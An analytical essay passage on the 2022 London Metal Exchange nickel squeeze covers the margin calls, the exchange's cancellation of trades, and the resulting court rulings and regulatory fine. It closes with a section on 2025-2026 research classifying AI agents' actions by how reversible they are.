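A producer that expects nickel to get cheaper can agree today to sell metal at a fixed price in three months' time. This gives it a short position, which gains value when the price falls and loses value when it rises. In principle a rise shouldn't hurt the producer, because its metal is worth more. But the clearing house demands cash as soon as the price rises, and the producer may not sell the metal for months. If it has sold 10,000 tonnes in advance, it must come up with $10 million for every $1,000 rise in the price per tonne.

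The LME's contract covers only nickel that is more than 99.8% pure, while half the world's supply is nickel pig iron, which contains far less nickel. Its producers often hedged with LME contracts but sold their product at local prices. If the LME price rose faster than the local price, they lost more on the contracts than they gained on the metal.

The London Metal Exchange later hired the consultancy Oliver Wyman to investigate. The exchange's *LME Group Response to Oliver Wyman Independent Review* (2023) includes the consultancy's findings. Four companies each had short positions of between 78,000 and 144,000 tonnes. Even the smallest position was about as large as all the nickel in the exchange's warehouses, and larger than a normal day's trading.

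Tsingshan, a Chinese producer of nickel and stainless steel, was the best known of the short sellers. Heilbron reports estimates of its position ranging from 100,000 to 300,000 tonnes, though the consultants, who had the members' data, found no short position above 144,000. Only about a fifth of its position was on the exchange. The rest was in private contracts with banks, which the exchange couldn't fully see.

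Private contracts still affected the exchange, because the banks hedged them there. Suppose a producer privately agrees to sell a bank 6,000 tonnes at $20,000 a tonne, and the bank sells 6,000 tonnes on the exchange at the same price. The bank neither gains nor loses when the price moves, as long as the producer pays. If the price rises to $50,000, the bank owes the clearing house $180 million and the producer owes the bank $180 million. If the producer misses that payment, the bank has to cover the $180 million itself and will lose another $6 million for every further $1,000 rise. To limit its losses, it can buy 6,000 tonnes on the exchange, which pushes the price up.

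### How the price fed on itself

Nickel rose with other metals after Russia, a large producer, invaded Ukraine on 24 February. On Friday 4 March it began to rise independently of them. Smaller producers and traders were buying to close their short positions, and few people wanted to sell. The exchange's clearing house, LME Clear, made margin calls of over $3.5 billion.

| Time | Price per tonne |
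|---|---|
| 3 March, end of trading | $27,112 |
| 4 March, end of trading | $29,130 |
| 7 March, 07:00 | About $36,000 |
| 7 March, end of trading | $50,300 |
| 8 March, 04:49 | $60,000 |
| 8 March, 05:44 | $70,000 |
| 8 March, 06:08 | $101,365 |
| 8 March, 06:33 | $80,010 |

When trading resumed in the early hours of Monday 7 March, firms closed short positions of about 7,800 tonnes, a small amount by normal standards. But offers to sell had almost vanished, so the price rose by 21% in six hours. At about 07:30 LME Clear demanded $5.1 billion by 09:00. Four members missed the deadline, and one of them still hadn't paid by the end of the day.

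Some of the largest short sellers then began to miss payments on their private contracts, and the banks and brokers on the other side started buying on the exchange to protect themselves. Their purchases raised the price, which led to new margin calls and more buying. LME Clear stopped making calls at 13:30 because members were under so much strain, and added what they owed to the overnight call. Members paid nearly $16 billion in total for the two days.

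Home (2023) wrote for Reuters that four large short sellers and one financial buyer were at the core of the crisis. The financial buyer had held no significant nickel position before 7 March, when it accounted for 13% of net buying. But most of the buying between 4 and 8 March came from firms that had short positions or had dealt with someone who did.

This buying hardly reduced the largest short positions. According to the London Metal Exchange's review, the five biggest short sellers together had 366,000 tonnes to cover at the start of 4 March and 342,000 at the end of 7 March. By then the price had nearly doubled, and over 90% of the tonnage was still exposed to further price rises.

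Just after midnight, the press reported a rumour that one member had been unable to pay its margin calls on time. The price then doubled between 01:00 and 06:08, although firms closed short positions of only about 8,400 tonnes that morning. When the two main buyers stopped buying at $100,000, the price fell by a fifth within minutes. A price that depends so heavily on two buyers is a poor measure of what nickel is worth to a steelmaker.

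### The price bands

The LME had price bands, but its staff suspended them for nickel at 04:49, when the price was about $60,000. High Court judges Swift and Bright (2023), in *Elliott Associates L.P. v The London Metal Exchange*, thought this made no real difference. The bands were there to catch mistakes, and traders could have a blocked trade accepted by confirming to the exchange that they meant it.

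The UK's financial regulator, the FCA, fined the exchange £9.2 million (*Final Notice*, 2025). FOW (2025) quotes its finding that the exchange's failings let the price rise much faster than it otherwise could have. Only fairly junior staff were on duty at the time. Both views may be partly right. A price band that only requires traders to confirm can't stop a determined buyer, but confirming each trade takes time, and the price rose from $70,000 to over $101,000 in 24 minutes.

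Clifford Chance's *FCA LME Fine Highlights Disorderly Market Control Weaknesses* (2025) reports the exchange's reply that the regulator had not found that the bands could have prevented the disorder. It adds that the exchange later limited each day's price change to 15%. Starting from Friday's price, such a limit would have held nickel to about $33,500 on 7 March and $38,500 on 8 March. The short sellers would have had more time to raise cash, though perhaps nobody would have sold to them at those prices.

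### The morning of 8 March

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 01:00 | Trading opens at about $50,000 |
| 01:37 | The trading firm Jane Street makes its first nickel trade of the day |
| 04:23 | The investment firm Elliott makes its first |
| 04:49 | Staff suspend the price bands |
| 05:30 | Matthew Chamberlain, the exchange's chief executive, wakes up |
| 05:50 | Chamberlain concludes that the market is disorderly |
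| 06:08 | The price peaks at $101,365 |
| 06:16 | LME Clear freezes the price it uses for margin calls at the level of 7 March |
| 07:24 | A spreadsheet estimates the margin calls due at current prices |
| 07:30 | Executives meet and agree to suspend trading |
| 08:15 | Nickel trading stops |
| 09:00 | Executives meet to decide what to do about the morning's trades |
| 12:05 | The exchange announces that it is cancelling them |

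To judge whether the market was disorderly, Chamberlain checked on his phone for anything in the news or the physical nickel market that could explain the price. He found nothing. He did not know that several companies had large short positions, though the press had written about Tsingshan's.

When the exchange suspended trading, it warned that it might reverse or adjust trades made before 08:15. For almost four hours, anyone who had traded that morning didn't know whether their trades would stand. The exchange couldn't take much longer to decide, because trading in other metals continued. LME Clear had to work out what each member owed across all metals, and a member that might soon default on its nickel positions could meanwhile make new trades in copper or zinc.

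Swift and Bright describe the four options at the 09:00 meeting:

- **Let the trades stand and use their prices for margin calls.** Members would owe another $19.75 billion, and LME Clear expected at least five of them to default.
- **Let the trades stand but keep using the price from 7 March.** Members would owe another $750 million. The head of LME Clear refused, because he didn't know what nickel was worth that morning and feared holding too little collateral. He also thought that some members might still default.
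- **Adjust the prices of the trades.** The executives considered this unfair, because the two sides might never have agreed to trade at the new prices.
- **Cancel the trades.**

CME Group usually adjusts the price of a mistaken trade, which it can do because it can estimate what the price would have been without the mistake. The LME's executives had no such estimate for the morning of 8 March.

Nobody at the meeting could say when the market had become disorderly, so the exchange went back to the end of trading on 7 March, which Chamberlain saw as the market's last known good state. This resembled a rollback of the nickel market alone, and its main drawback was the same as a rollback's, because it erased trades from the first hour, when the price was still about $50,000, along with those at $100,000. If the exchange had applied the 60% threshold used after the flash crash to the previous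 evening's price, trades below about $80,500 would have stood.

The exchange emailed its members lists of trades that they had to cancel or reverse the same day. Sources differ on the number and value of these trades. Heilbron reports figures of 5,000 to 9,000 trades, worth $3.9 billion to $12 billion, and Swift and Bright give about $12 billion. Neither source explains the gap. Heilbron mentions that the total may be higher if it includes trades that LME Clear had not yet cleared, so the lower figures may omit some of them.

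### What the exchange thought would happen otherwise

Elliott and Jane Street later sued, without success. In its defence, the LME submitted an estimate of what would have happened if LME Clear had made its margin calls as usual. Heilbron sets it out:

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| LME Clear demands more margin | $19.75 billion |
| Seven members default, and LME Clear loses money closing their positions | $2.6 billion |
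| The part of that loss beyond the collateral and default fund it already holds | $220 million |
| LME Clear calls on the surviving members to cover this and refill the default fund | $1.17 billion |
| Five more members default, causing a further loss | $170 million |

Twelve of LME Clear's 45 members would have defaulted. The loss is much smaller than the margin calls because most members would have paid. The margin they paid would also have gone to members whose positions had gained, so it would not have been lost.

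The second round of defaults would have come from the clearing house's demands for cash, but Heilbron questions whether it would have made them all at once. Clearing houses collect a default fund in advance partly to avoid asking surviving members for cash in a crisis, and refilling the fund immediately would defeat that purpose. If LME Clear had asked only for the missing $220 million, some of those five members might have avoided default.

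These are the defendant's own estimates of what would have happened if it had not cancelled the trades, and the exchange had good reason to make that outcome look bad. The estimates also depend on its judgement of which members could find the cash. Members had already paid nearly $16 billion, which might mean that they were financially stronger than the exchange feared or that they had no cash left.

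Some of the evidence predates the lawsuit, though. The 07:24 spreadsheet showed at least five predicted defaults, which the exchange later raised to seven. Two members had told LME Clear on 7 March that they were out of cash, when it was asking for about a third as much margin.

Heilbron also compared margin calls with collateral, using figures that clearing houses publish. In early 2022, one account at LME Clear received a margin call that exceeded its collateral by $2 billion, almost twice the default fund. At a group of other large clearing houses, no such gap had ever exceeded half of their default funds. The account holder may well have paid, but if it hadn't, that account alone could have emptied the fund. So there is good reason to believe that several members might have defaulted, but much less reason to believe that exactly 12 would have.

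### Who would have paid, and who did

When a member defaults, a clearing house covers the loss in a fixed order. LME Clear first uses the defaulting member's collateral and default fund contribution. It then uses some of its own capital, followed by the surviving members' contributions, and finally asks those members for more.

The table applies this order to the first seven defaults and compares it with the cancellation. The collateral figure is Heilbron's own estimate.

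| Who pays | Normal order of losses | Cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| The seven defaulting members | About $1.3 billion in collateral, plus their part of the default fund | Nothing |
| LME Clear | $22.75 million | Nothing |
| The other members | The rest of the $1.1 billion default fund, plus $220 million | Nothing |
| Traders who sold at high prices on 8 March | Nothing, if LME Clear can meet its debts | About $1.3 billion in lost gains |

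The two figures of $1.3 billion match by coincidence. Elliott put its own lost profit at $456 million and Jane Street at $15 million.

Under the normal order for covering losses from a default, most of the money would have come from firms that had some part in the risk. The defaulting members had taken or accepted positions they couldn't afford, and LME Clear had decided how much collateral to hold against them. Charging the other members is harder to justify, because a careful firm would have paid for other firms' mistakes. But they had joined on those terms and had contributed to a fund for this purpose. The cancellation put the loss on people who had sold nickel to desperate buyers, rather than on any of these firms.

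Even under the normal order, LME Clear might have been unable to pay the sellers their gains in full if defaults had continued after the default fund was empty.

Traders who had bought nickel before 8 March and still held it also lost from the cancellation, because they would have received most of the $19.75 billion. But they kept their contracts, so if the high price had reflected a real shortage, they would have collected their gains once trading resumed. Traders whose 8 March sales were cancelled had no contracts left to gain from.

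### What each step achieved

The freeze, the suspension and the cancellation all helped the short sellers, in different ways.

Because of the freeze at 06:16, they didn't have to find cash to cover that morning's price rise, at least on the exchange. But the freeze also exposed LME Clear to more risk. If a member had defaulted at 08:00, its debts would have been based on a price of $80,000 and its collateral on a price of $50,000.

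The suspension at 08:15 prevented another surge and stopped LME Clear's possible losses from growing. It couldn't undo the peak two hours earlier, and it stopped everyone from trading, including firms that needed to buy or sell for ordinary reasons. Nickel trading didn't resume until 16 March.

The freeze and the suspension only gained time, but the cancellation reduced what the short sellers owed by removing the trades that had set the higher price. Many private contracts used the exchange's price to calculate margin, so the cancellation also reduced the banks' claims on their customers. Press estimates that Heilbron collected suggest that the exchange's measures together cut Tsingshan's margin bill from about $15 billion to between $4.5 billion and $8 billion.

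But most of this relief didn't depend on voiding the trades. Keeping the trades but using the old price for margin would have cut margin calls by 96%, from $19.75 billion to $750 million. Part of the remaining $750 million would probably have come from firms that had bought that morning, since a firm that had paid $80,000 a tonne would immediately have shown a loss of $30,000 a tonne against the old price.

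The cancellation mattered mainly because LME Clear refused to keep using the old price while the new trades stood, on the grounds that nobody knew what nickel was worth. Nobody knew after the cancellation either, yet LME Clear went on using the old price for all the older contracts. Andrew Dodsworth, a former LME manager who gave evidence for Elliott and Jane Street, argued that if the old price was safe enough then, it would have been safe enough with the trades in place. Swift and Bright accepted the clearing house's caution as reasonable. Keeping the trades would have been somewhat riskier because it would have added new positions at extreme prices, but the sources don't show how much riskier.

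The Court of Appeal later held that the exchange had "effectively no choice" but to cancel the trades (Freshfields, *The English Court of Appeal upholds dismissal of LME nickel crisis claims*, 2024). This conclusion is persuasive if LME Clear's refusal could not be changed, but less so if LME Clear could have accepted the extra risk for a few days.

The cancellation also didn't remove the cause of the crisis. Firms that had bought nickel that morning to close short positions no longer had to pay $80,000 or $100,000 a tonne, but they got those positions back and would lose money if the price rose again. The cancellation kept the failure from spreading on 8 March, but Tsingshan wasn't safe until a week later, when its banks and brokers agreed not to demand margin or close its positions for a time, and a group of lenders gave it emergency credit.

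### Why it mattered that nobody had made a mistake

The nickel sellers had less warning that their trades might be cancelled than someone who buys a $40 share for a cent. The price had risen through thousands of trades over three days, and on the afternoon of 7 March the exchange's own committee had attributed the rise to the war and the fear of sanctions. Someone who sold at $52,000 early the next morning had no reason to expect a cancellation. A seller at $100,000 might have had doubts, but there was no published threshold for checking which prices were safe.

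A liability rule like CME Group's wouldn't have helped, because nobody had entered a bad order. The crisis came from many firms' decisions, some of them made months earlier, and each purchase on 8 March was a sensible way for the buyer to limit its losses.

Like people who buy in a crash, the sellers were also helping to end the crisis, because a squeeze stops once enough people will sell to the trapped buyers. Cancelling trades after a squeeze therefore takes the reward from people who helped to end it, whereas someone who trades at a wrong price caused by a typing error has usually done little to help anyone.

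### The sellers could afford it

The cancellation didn't move the crisis from the buyers to the sellers because, as Heilbron points out, the profitable trades were largely speculation rather than hedging.

Suppose a speculator sells 1,000 tonnes of nickel on the exchange at $80,000 a tonne, and a metal dealer does the same after buying 1,000 tonnes privately at $78,000. The exchange cancels both sales, and the price falls back to $50,000. The speculator misses out on a $30 million gain but is no worse off than the day before. The dealer had expected to make $2 million and now has metal worth $28 million less than it cost. If the dealer had borrowed the money to buy it, the cancellation could have bankrupted a firm that had taken almost no price risk.

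The exchange didn't know in advance that the sellers would be mostly speculators. LME Clear's two spreadsheets that morning estimated which members might default if the trades stood. Neither covered what would happen to the sellers if the exchange cancelled the trades.

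## Courts, regulators and traders judge the nickel cancellation, 2022–2026

Two of the sellers sued the exchange, the investment firm Elliott for $456 million in lost profit and the trading firm Jane Street for $15 million. Both lost in the High Court in November 2023, and Elliott lost again in the Court of Appeal in October 2024. In March 2025 the UK's financial regulator fined the exchange for how it had handled the price rise, not for cancelling the trades.

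So the cancellation was lawful. Whether it was wise is a separate question, which the judges didn't have to answer.

### What the judges were deciding

Elliott and Jane Street couldn't sue the exchange for breach of contract the way B2C2 had sued Quoine in Singapore, because they traded through the exchange's members and had no contract with it. According to Brick Court Chambers' *Court of Appeal rejects $12 billion challenge to London Metal Exchange* (2024), UK law also protects the exchange from claims for damages over its work as a regulator, except under the Human Rights Act. The two firms therefore claimed damages under that Act and sought judicial review, in which a court checks whether a public body acted lawfully. The LME is a profit-making company, but it accepted that it acts as a public body when it regulates its market.

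In a judicial review, the judges ask whether the body had the power it used, followed a fair procedure and made a decision that a reasonable body could have made. Swift and Bright, who heard the first case, gave the exchange extra leeway because its executives were specialists deciding a technical question under pressure. They said that Andrew Dodsworth, the sellers' expert, used much of his evidence to criticise the merits of the decisions, which did little to show whether they were lawful.

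The judges also relied heavily on the executives' account of the morning. Nobody had taken formal notes at the meetings, and the sellers didn't ask to cross-examine the executives on the statements they wrote later. Emails and the two spreadsheets support parts of the account, but the judgment is better evidence of what an exchange is allowed to do than of how carefully this one weighed its options.

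### A power with no time limit

The exchange relied on a rule that lets it "cancel, vary or correct" any trade when it considers this appropriate. The sellers argued that the rule was narrower than its wording suggested. A separate rule on mistaken trades refers to published procedures, and a European technical standard, which the UK kept after Brexit, requires exchanges to publish a cancellation policy. The sellers said the exchange had no published procedure for a situation like that of 8 March.

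The only limit Swift and Bright accepted was that the exchange could use the power only in exceptional cases, which the exchange didn't dispute. They held that the rule on mistaken trades was separate, and that the technical standard didn't restrict the power because the standard concerned algorithmic trading. The Court of Appeal added that the law had required the exchange to have a power to cancel trades after an extreme price movement, according to City AM's *Elliott’s appeal over London Metal Exchange nickel shutdown dismissed* (2024).

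The point about algorithmic trading looks less convincing in Jane Street's case, because its trades went through the exchange's electronic platform, which the FCA later described as an algorithmic trading platform. The FCA fined the exchange partly under the same article of the technical standard, though that part of the case concerned price bands.

Heilbron points out that the cancellation rule sets no limit on how old the trades can be. The exchange went back eight hours, and a trader reading the rulebook couldn't have ruled out a longer period. Traders on CME Group's exchanges, by comparison, have eight minutes to ask for a review.

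Elliott and Jane Street had nevertheless agreed to the rule, because members must include the exchange's rules in their contracts with customers. Swift and Bright reasoned that experienced firms with their own lawyers must have understood the power and chosen to trust the exchange with it. They could have traded nickel privately or not at all. That is a fair assumption about a hedge fund, but it would be much less fair to someone whose AI agent had accepted a hub's terms while booking a builder.

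### What counts as a disorderly market?

The exchange had cancelled the trades because it thought the market was disorderly, but neither the law nor its rulebook defines the term. The judges heard three versions:

| Source | Test | Nickel on the morning of 8 March |
|---|---|---|
| IOSCO | Prices follow each other rationally and track the underlying commodity | Disorderly |
| Nasdaq | Excessive volatility without news makes a market disorderly | Disorderly |
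| Dodsworth | Traders can reach the market, orders match, prices are published, and nobody is trading in error or abusively | Orderly, however high the price |

Swift and Bright rejected Dodsworth's test, partly because he cited no source for it. They held that a reasonable exchange could adopt any of several definitions, and that the approach taken by Matthew Chamberlain, the chief executive, was consistent with those of IOSCO and Nasdaq.

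The sellers also complained that Chamberlain hadn't investigated. They said an investigation would have shown that short sellers buying to close their positions explained the price. This argument depends on Dodsworth's test. IOSCO and Nasdaq mention such buying, or the lopsided positions behind it, as a possible cause of disorder.

The ruling gives exchanges room to deal with unforeseen events, but traders can't tell in advance when their trades might be cancelled. On 7 March the price rose by about two thirds, and the exchange still considered the market orderly. That evening a member of the exchange asked why it hadn't set a price limit. According to the FCA, a board member replied that a committee had discussed halting trading after a rise of, say, 10%, but had not thought it appropriate to make specific rules. The US stock exchanges had adopted fixed thresholds in 2010 to avoid this kind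 of uncertainty.

### Protecting members from default

Elliott and Jane Street argued that an exchange should not rescue traders from their own bad decisions, especially at other traders' expense. The exchange replied that one round of defaults could set off another and threaten the whole market.

The judges considered this a proper reason to act. According to Heilbron's summary of the ruling, defaults could have spread between firms and into other metals markets. The appeal judges regarded the cancellation as vital to market stability, according to Mining Weekly's *Hedge fund Elliott loses appeal against dismissal of LME nickel lawsuit*. One of them, Stephen Males, called the price movement "a once in a generation event".

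This answers the complaint about the exchange's purpose. But even with a legitimate purpose, the exchange may still have had a less drastic remedy, such as keeping the trades and using the old price for margin calls for a few days.

### Should the exchange have asked the sellers?

The exchange consulted none of the sellers, and Chamberlain said that nobody considered doing so. The FCA reports that several worried members on the other side did contact the exchange between about 6:00 and 7:20 a.m. One emailed at 6:30 to say that the exchange now had to cancel the morning's trades and go back to the previous evening's price, which it did five and a half hours later.

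Swift and Bright did not consider the lack of consultation unfair. The rules didn't require it, the matter was urgent, and the exchange would first have had to identify customers with whom it had no direct relationship. They also accepted Chamberlain's argument that consultation would have been pointless because everyone would have supported whatever suited them, though they were slightly sceptical that he had thought of this at the time.

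It was obvious what the sellers wanted, but not how many of them had hedged their sales and so might be ruined by a cancellation. The exchange could have asked its members, who knew their customers, for a quick answer. The answers might have been incomplete or self-serving, but the exchange would have had some information about the sellers before deciding.

### When does a trade become property?

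The Human Rights Act protects people's possessions, so damages depended on whether a trade that the exchange could still cancel counted as a possession. On the LME, two traders first agree on terms. The exchange and its clearing house then check the details and create contracts with the members on each side. The customer has a full contract with its own member only after those steps.

Jane Street and Elliott had reached different stages when trading stopped:

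| | Jane Street | Elliott |
|---|---|---|
| Where it traded | Electronic platform | Off the platform, directly with members |
| Stage reached | Full contract | Agreed, but not fully cleared |
| High Court, 2023 | Property, which the exchange lawfully took away | Not property |
| Court of Appeal, 2024 | Not part of the appeal | Property, but always subject to cancellation |

Under the 2023 ruling, a trader's rights could depend on how quickly someone processed the paperwork. The Court of Appeal ended that dependence. It held that Elliott's agreed trades had "clear economic value" and were therefore property, according to Linklaters' *Where public law and commercial contracts collide*. Stephenson Harwood's *Court of Appeal finds for London Metal Exchange* treats this change as the most notable part of a judgment that otherwise endorsed nearly all of the earlier one.

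This made no difference to the result, because the exchange's rules had given it the power to cancel from the start. Elliott had only ever owned trades that the exchange could cancel. On this reasoning, a hub's rulebook largely determines how secure its users' deals are. If the rules let the hub reverse a deal in exceptional cases, a user has no legally protected right to keep a deal reversed in that way.

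The Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal on 29 January 2025, according to the LME's *Judicial review* web page. Three other groups of traders, which had paused their claims to await the outcome, then dropped them. One group, led by the hedge fund AQR, had sought £80 million.

### What the regulator punished

The FCA's penalty of £9.2 million was its first against a UK exchange of this kind. It covers failings between January 2018 and the morning of 8 March 2022:

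- The exchange had not trained the staff who watched the market to recognise disorder without a technical cause, or made clear when they should call a senior manager.
- Overnight, the staff in Hong Kong sent their warnings to mailboxes that nobody was monitoring.
- Staff switched off the price bands for nickel for more than three hours while the market was under severe stress.
- The exchange had no written guidance on when staff could switch the bands off. Until March 2021 it had none on the purpose of one of its two types of band.
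- It failed to publish proper information about that band, or about the staff's practice of switching both off.

None of these failings concerns the decision to cancel. The regulator neither approved nor criticised it.

One band limited the gap between consecutive nickel trades, and staff had widened it to $540 that night. The other limited how far the price could move in an hour, and staff had widened it from $2,350 to $6,000 the day before. After they switched off both, the price, then about $60,000 a tonne, rose by more than $41,000 in 79 minutes. Two trades eight seconds apart differed by $5,300.

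If the hourly limit had stayed at $6,000, the price could have reached about $73,000 by 7:00, instead of the actual price of about $80,000. The clearing house used the 7:00 price to estimate margin calls of $19.75 billion. Margin rises roughly in line with the price, so members would have owed about $15 billion instead, and several might still have been unable to pay. The limit would have helped more by slowing the price rise, which would have given staff more time to wake a manager.

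In 2021 an outside reviewer warned the exchange that its price bands would do little to restrain prices in a volatile market. The exchange answered that the reviewer hadn't known about the hourly band. That same year its own staff reported that switching off the bands left the market unprotected against mistaken orders.

Senior managers didn't know that the price bands were switched off when they decided to cancel the trades. They found out around the next day. The FCA asked about the bands on 6 April, but the exchange didn't tell the regulator until 19 May. The FCA did not think the exchange had meant to mislead it.

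This weakens the case that the sellers should have borne the cost, though it doesn't make the cancellation unlawful. The exchange's own failings had helped the price rise so fast, and the sellers had no part in them. The fine went to the regulator, so it didn't compensate the sellers, and it was only about 1% of the $1.3 billion in gains they lost.

The FCA said that the exchange "should have been better prepared". It cut the £13.2 million penalty by 30% because the exchange accepted its findings. In a reply quoted in part by Finance Magnates, the exchange also welcomed the regulator's work on off-exchange trading. It had reason to, because the FCA agreed that the link between private contracts and the exchange had been the largest cause of the price swings.

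### How the exchange changed its rules

By the time nickel trading resumed on 16 March 2022, the exchange had introduced daily price limits for all its main industrial metals, set at 15% for nickel. It later began requiring members to report large off-exchange positions every week. In March 2023 it published a plan that included better methods of setting the price limits and closer real-time monitoring of trading. The exchange didn't resume nickel trading in the early hours of the London morning, when most of its managers are asleep, until that month.

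The price limit makes another mass cancellation less likely, because it caps how much margin members can suddenly owe. If a 15% limit had applied on 8 March, the price could have risen by only about $7,500 that day. By a rough calculation, the new margin calls would have come to about $5 billion instead of $19.75 billion. But several members had missed the deadline for a call of about that size the previous morning, and the price can keep rising to the limit on each following day.

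Weekly reports would have shown the exchange how large the short positions were before the crisis, but they would have been too infrequent to keep up with a price that doubled in five hours.

None of the reforms that the FCA lists narrows the LME's power to cancel trades. The US stock exchanges gave up most of their power to do so once they had price bands. The LME added price limits but kept a broad power to cancel, so its traders still have no published threshold for when a trade is safe from cancellation.

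### Did traders lose trust?

After the 2023 judgment, an Elliott spokesperson said it "raises fundamental questions for UK market participants", according to The Independent's *US hedge fund loses £360m legal challenge against London Metal Exchange*. Elliott had just lost $456 million and could be expected to say this, so what traders did with their money is better evidence.

In 2021 traders bought and sold an average of 66,000 tonnes of nickel a day on the exchange in ordinary single trades. Open interest, the total of unsettled contracts, averaged 1.3 million tonnes. Heilbron reports that trading fell after the crisis and attributes this to lasting concern about the soundness of the market. Some people speculated that nickel trading might move to CME Group. Heilbron's volume data end in 2023 and he gives no later figure for open interest, so his figures don't show whether trading had recovered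 by 2026.

The fall in trading is what one would expect if people feared another cancellation. It also has several other possible causes:

- The price spike inflicted heavy losses on some of the market's largest users and showed everyone else how dangerous a short position could be.
- The suspension left firms unable to hedge on the exchange for a week, so some may have found another way to do it.
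- For a year the market was closed during Asian trading hours, and on several days prices hit the new limits and trading stopped.
- The war put supplies from Russia in doubt, which made nickel riskier to trade anywhere.

Comparing nickel with the exchange's other metals might help separate these causes. The exchange has the same power to cancel copper trades, but copper had no such squeeze or suspension. If traders feared the power itself, some should have left the copper market too. The squeeze and suspension would be the more likely reason if traders left only nickel.

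Heilbron also looked at the ratings that large US banks give clearing houses and report to regulators for stress tests. Before the crisis, the banks put the chance that LME Clear would default within a year at about 1%, consistently below the average for clearing houses. In the following quarter, LME Clear's estimated risk rose by half a percentage point relative to the others, which closed the gap. Its credit rating fell by two and a half to three notches relative to the average.

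Comparing LME Clear with other clearing houses removes some of the effect of the war, which worried banks about all of them, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the cancellation. The ratings measure how likely a clearing house is to fail, not whether its customers can rely on their trades. A power to cancel trades makes LME Clear less likely to fail, so on its own it might have improved the rating. The main reason for the downgrade is probably that the banks had just learned that several members might default at once and that the default fund might not cover the losses.

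The FCA likewise concluded that the events of 7 and 8 March had undermined confidence in the market, and it linked this to the control failures it was punishing. There is therefore fairly good evidence that confidence fell, but little evidence of how much the cancellation contributed.

### When the hub has less to lose

Heilbron worries mainly about moral hazard at the clearing house. LME Clear stood to lose $22.75 million of its own capital if members defaulted, which gave it a reason to monitor them. It kept the money because the exchange cancelled the trades before any member defaulted.

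Suppose LME Clear could cut its yearly chance of losing its capital from 5% to 2% by spending $500,000 a year on closer monitoring. The monitoring would save it about $680,000 a year on average, so it would be worth buying. If LME Clear expected the exchange to cancel the trades in half of those cases, the saving would fall to about $340,000 and the monitoring would no longer be worth its cost.

Heilbron's argument is about how clearing houses will behave now that they know the courts will allow an exchange to cancel trades. He doesn't claim that LME Clear was careless in 2022 because it expected to be rescued. The power to cancel could affect behaviour even if it is used only once in a generation, because defaults large enough to reach a clearing house's own capital are also rare, and they are the cases in which the exchange would be most tempted to cancel.

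The effect may be small. The capital at risk was only about 2% of the $1.1 billion default fund, so it can't have been a strong incentive. A clearing house that lets a crisis develop can also lose customers and face years of litigation, and the regulator can fine its exchange for weak controls even if nobody defaults. But the court rulings removed one incentive, because an exchange that cancels trades lawfully owes nothing to the people who lose by it.

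Heilbron suggests two remedies. One is to limit the circumstances in which an exchange can cancel trades. The other is to allow mass cancellation only after the clearing house has lost its own capital, or after some of the default fund has been lost too. In the example, the monitoring would be worth its cost again, because cancelling could no longer save the $22.75 million.

The second remedy would have been hard to use on 8 March. LME Clear would first have had to declare members in default and close their positions. To do that, it would have needed someone to take over large short positions when hardly anyone wanted to sell. That could have pushed the price up again and caused the further defaults that the exchange was trying to prevent. The disputed trades would also have stood for longer, giving people more time to act on them.

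The clearing house could avoid the delay, in a variation that Heilbron doesn't discuss, by forfeiting its capital as soon as the exchange cancelled the trades and paying it to the traders who lost money from the cancellation. The nickel sellers would have recovered less than 2% of their lost gains, but LME Clear would have had the same reason to monitor its members as under the normal order of losses.

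The LME and LME Clear belong to the same group, and Chamberlain sat on both boards. Heilbron notes that such links make it easier for a clearing house to rely on cancellation, and that one serving exchanges owned by others might not be able to do so. Separate ownership would make a rescue less certain, giving the clearing house more reason to be careful. It would also have made it harder to deal with the trades and the margin calls together within a few hours.

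Neither of Heilbron's remedies protects hedged traders, who might default instead of the buyers. The exchange would then in effect be choosing which firms survived, and it can't choose well without seeing their private contracts. A cancellation can also lower the margin due on those contracts, easing members' problems at the expense of firms outside the exchange.

Traders who fear such treatment may stop using the clearing house and deal with each other privately. The exchange would then see even less of the risk. In early 2022, about four fifths of Tsingshan's short position was already in private contracts.

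## Software that lets AI agents undo their actions, 2025–2026

The London Metal Exchange could cancel both sides of a nickel trade because its rules bound both sides. A company whose AI agent books the wrong flight can't force the airline to cancel the ticket, but it can repair its own agent and try to cancel the booking. The software that researchers built in 2025 and 2026 either repairs the agent or tries to reverse its actions, usually for a single agent.

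### What an agent can forget and what it can't undo

An AI agent of this kind is a language model with some software around it. The model reads a text, called its context, which holds the user's instructions and a record of what has happened so far. When the model writes a command such as "book this flight", the software passes it to another program, called a tool, and adds the tool's reply to the context.

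In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) distinguish what an agent knows from what it has changed in the world. The software can always cut the context back to an earlier point, but the changes in the world may be permanent. Suppose a customer asks for a hotel in Lisbon in May, then switches to June after the agent has booked. Cutting back the context makes the agent forget the May booking, but the booking still stands. The agent is then less able to fix the problem because it doesn't know there is a booking to cancel.

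A more capable model wouldn't remove this limit, since it couldn't unsend an email or recall a settled payment either. Zhai and colleagues conclude that the solution is to change the tools and the order of work. Companies can give agents a way to cancel actions, and agents can leave irreversible steps until last.

### Sorting actions by how hard they are to undo

Zhai and colleagues sort agents' actions into four classes. Waghmare and Sufi use five in *Can You Undo It?* (2026), and suggest for each whether the agent may act without asking.

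| Waghmare and Sufi's class | What undoing it takes | Example | May the agent act alone? | Closest class in Zhai and colleagues, with their example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Reading a database | Yes | Idempotent: fetching a web page |
| R1, restorable | Putting back a saved state, if no outsider has seen the change | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Yes, but it must tell the user | Reversible: creating a file |
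| R2, compensable | A further action at a known, limited cost | Creating a database table | Only within an agreed budget | Compensable: booking a ticket that the airline will cancel for a fee |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Changing who has access to a system | No, it must ask each time | None |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing would be enough | Sending a document to an outsider | Never | Irreversible: deleting the only copy of some data |

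The two schemes classify email differently. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable, because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi treat anything deliberately sent to an outsider as irreversible, because the recipient has already read it. They are also more cautious about web requests. Once an agent has read any data, their software treats a visit to an unapproved site as irreversible, because the request can carry private information out.

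Their extra class, R3, covers actions that the agent can't put right by itself. If an airline gives refunds only through its call centre, buying a ticket would probably belong in R3, whereas Zhai and colleagues would have to class it as either compensable or irreversible. The stricter scheme fits financial markets better, since traders often acted on a false price before anyone could correct it.

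Tools are hard to rate consistently by how easily their actions can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools with help from an AI. Of the 203 tools that change anything, they rated 115 as irreversible. Sufi then rated a sample of 148 tools again, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions. Only 75 of the new ratings matched the draft, and 67 classed the tool's actions as harder to undo than the draft had.

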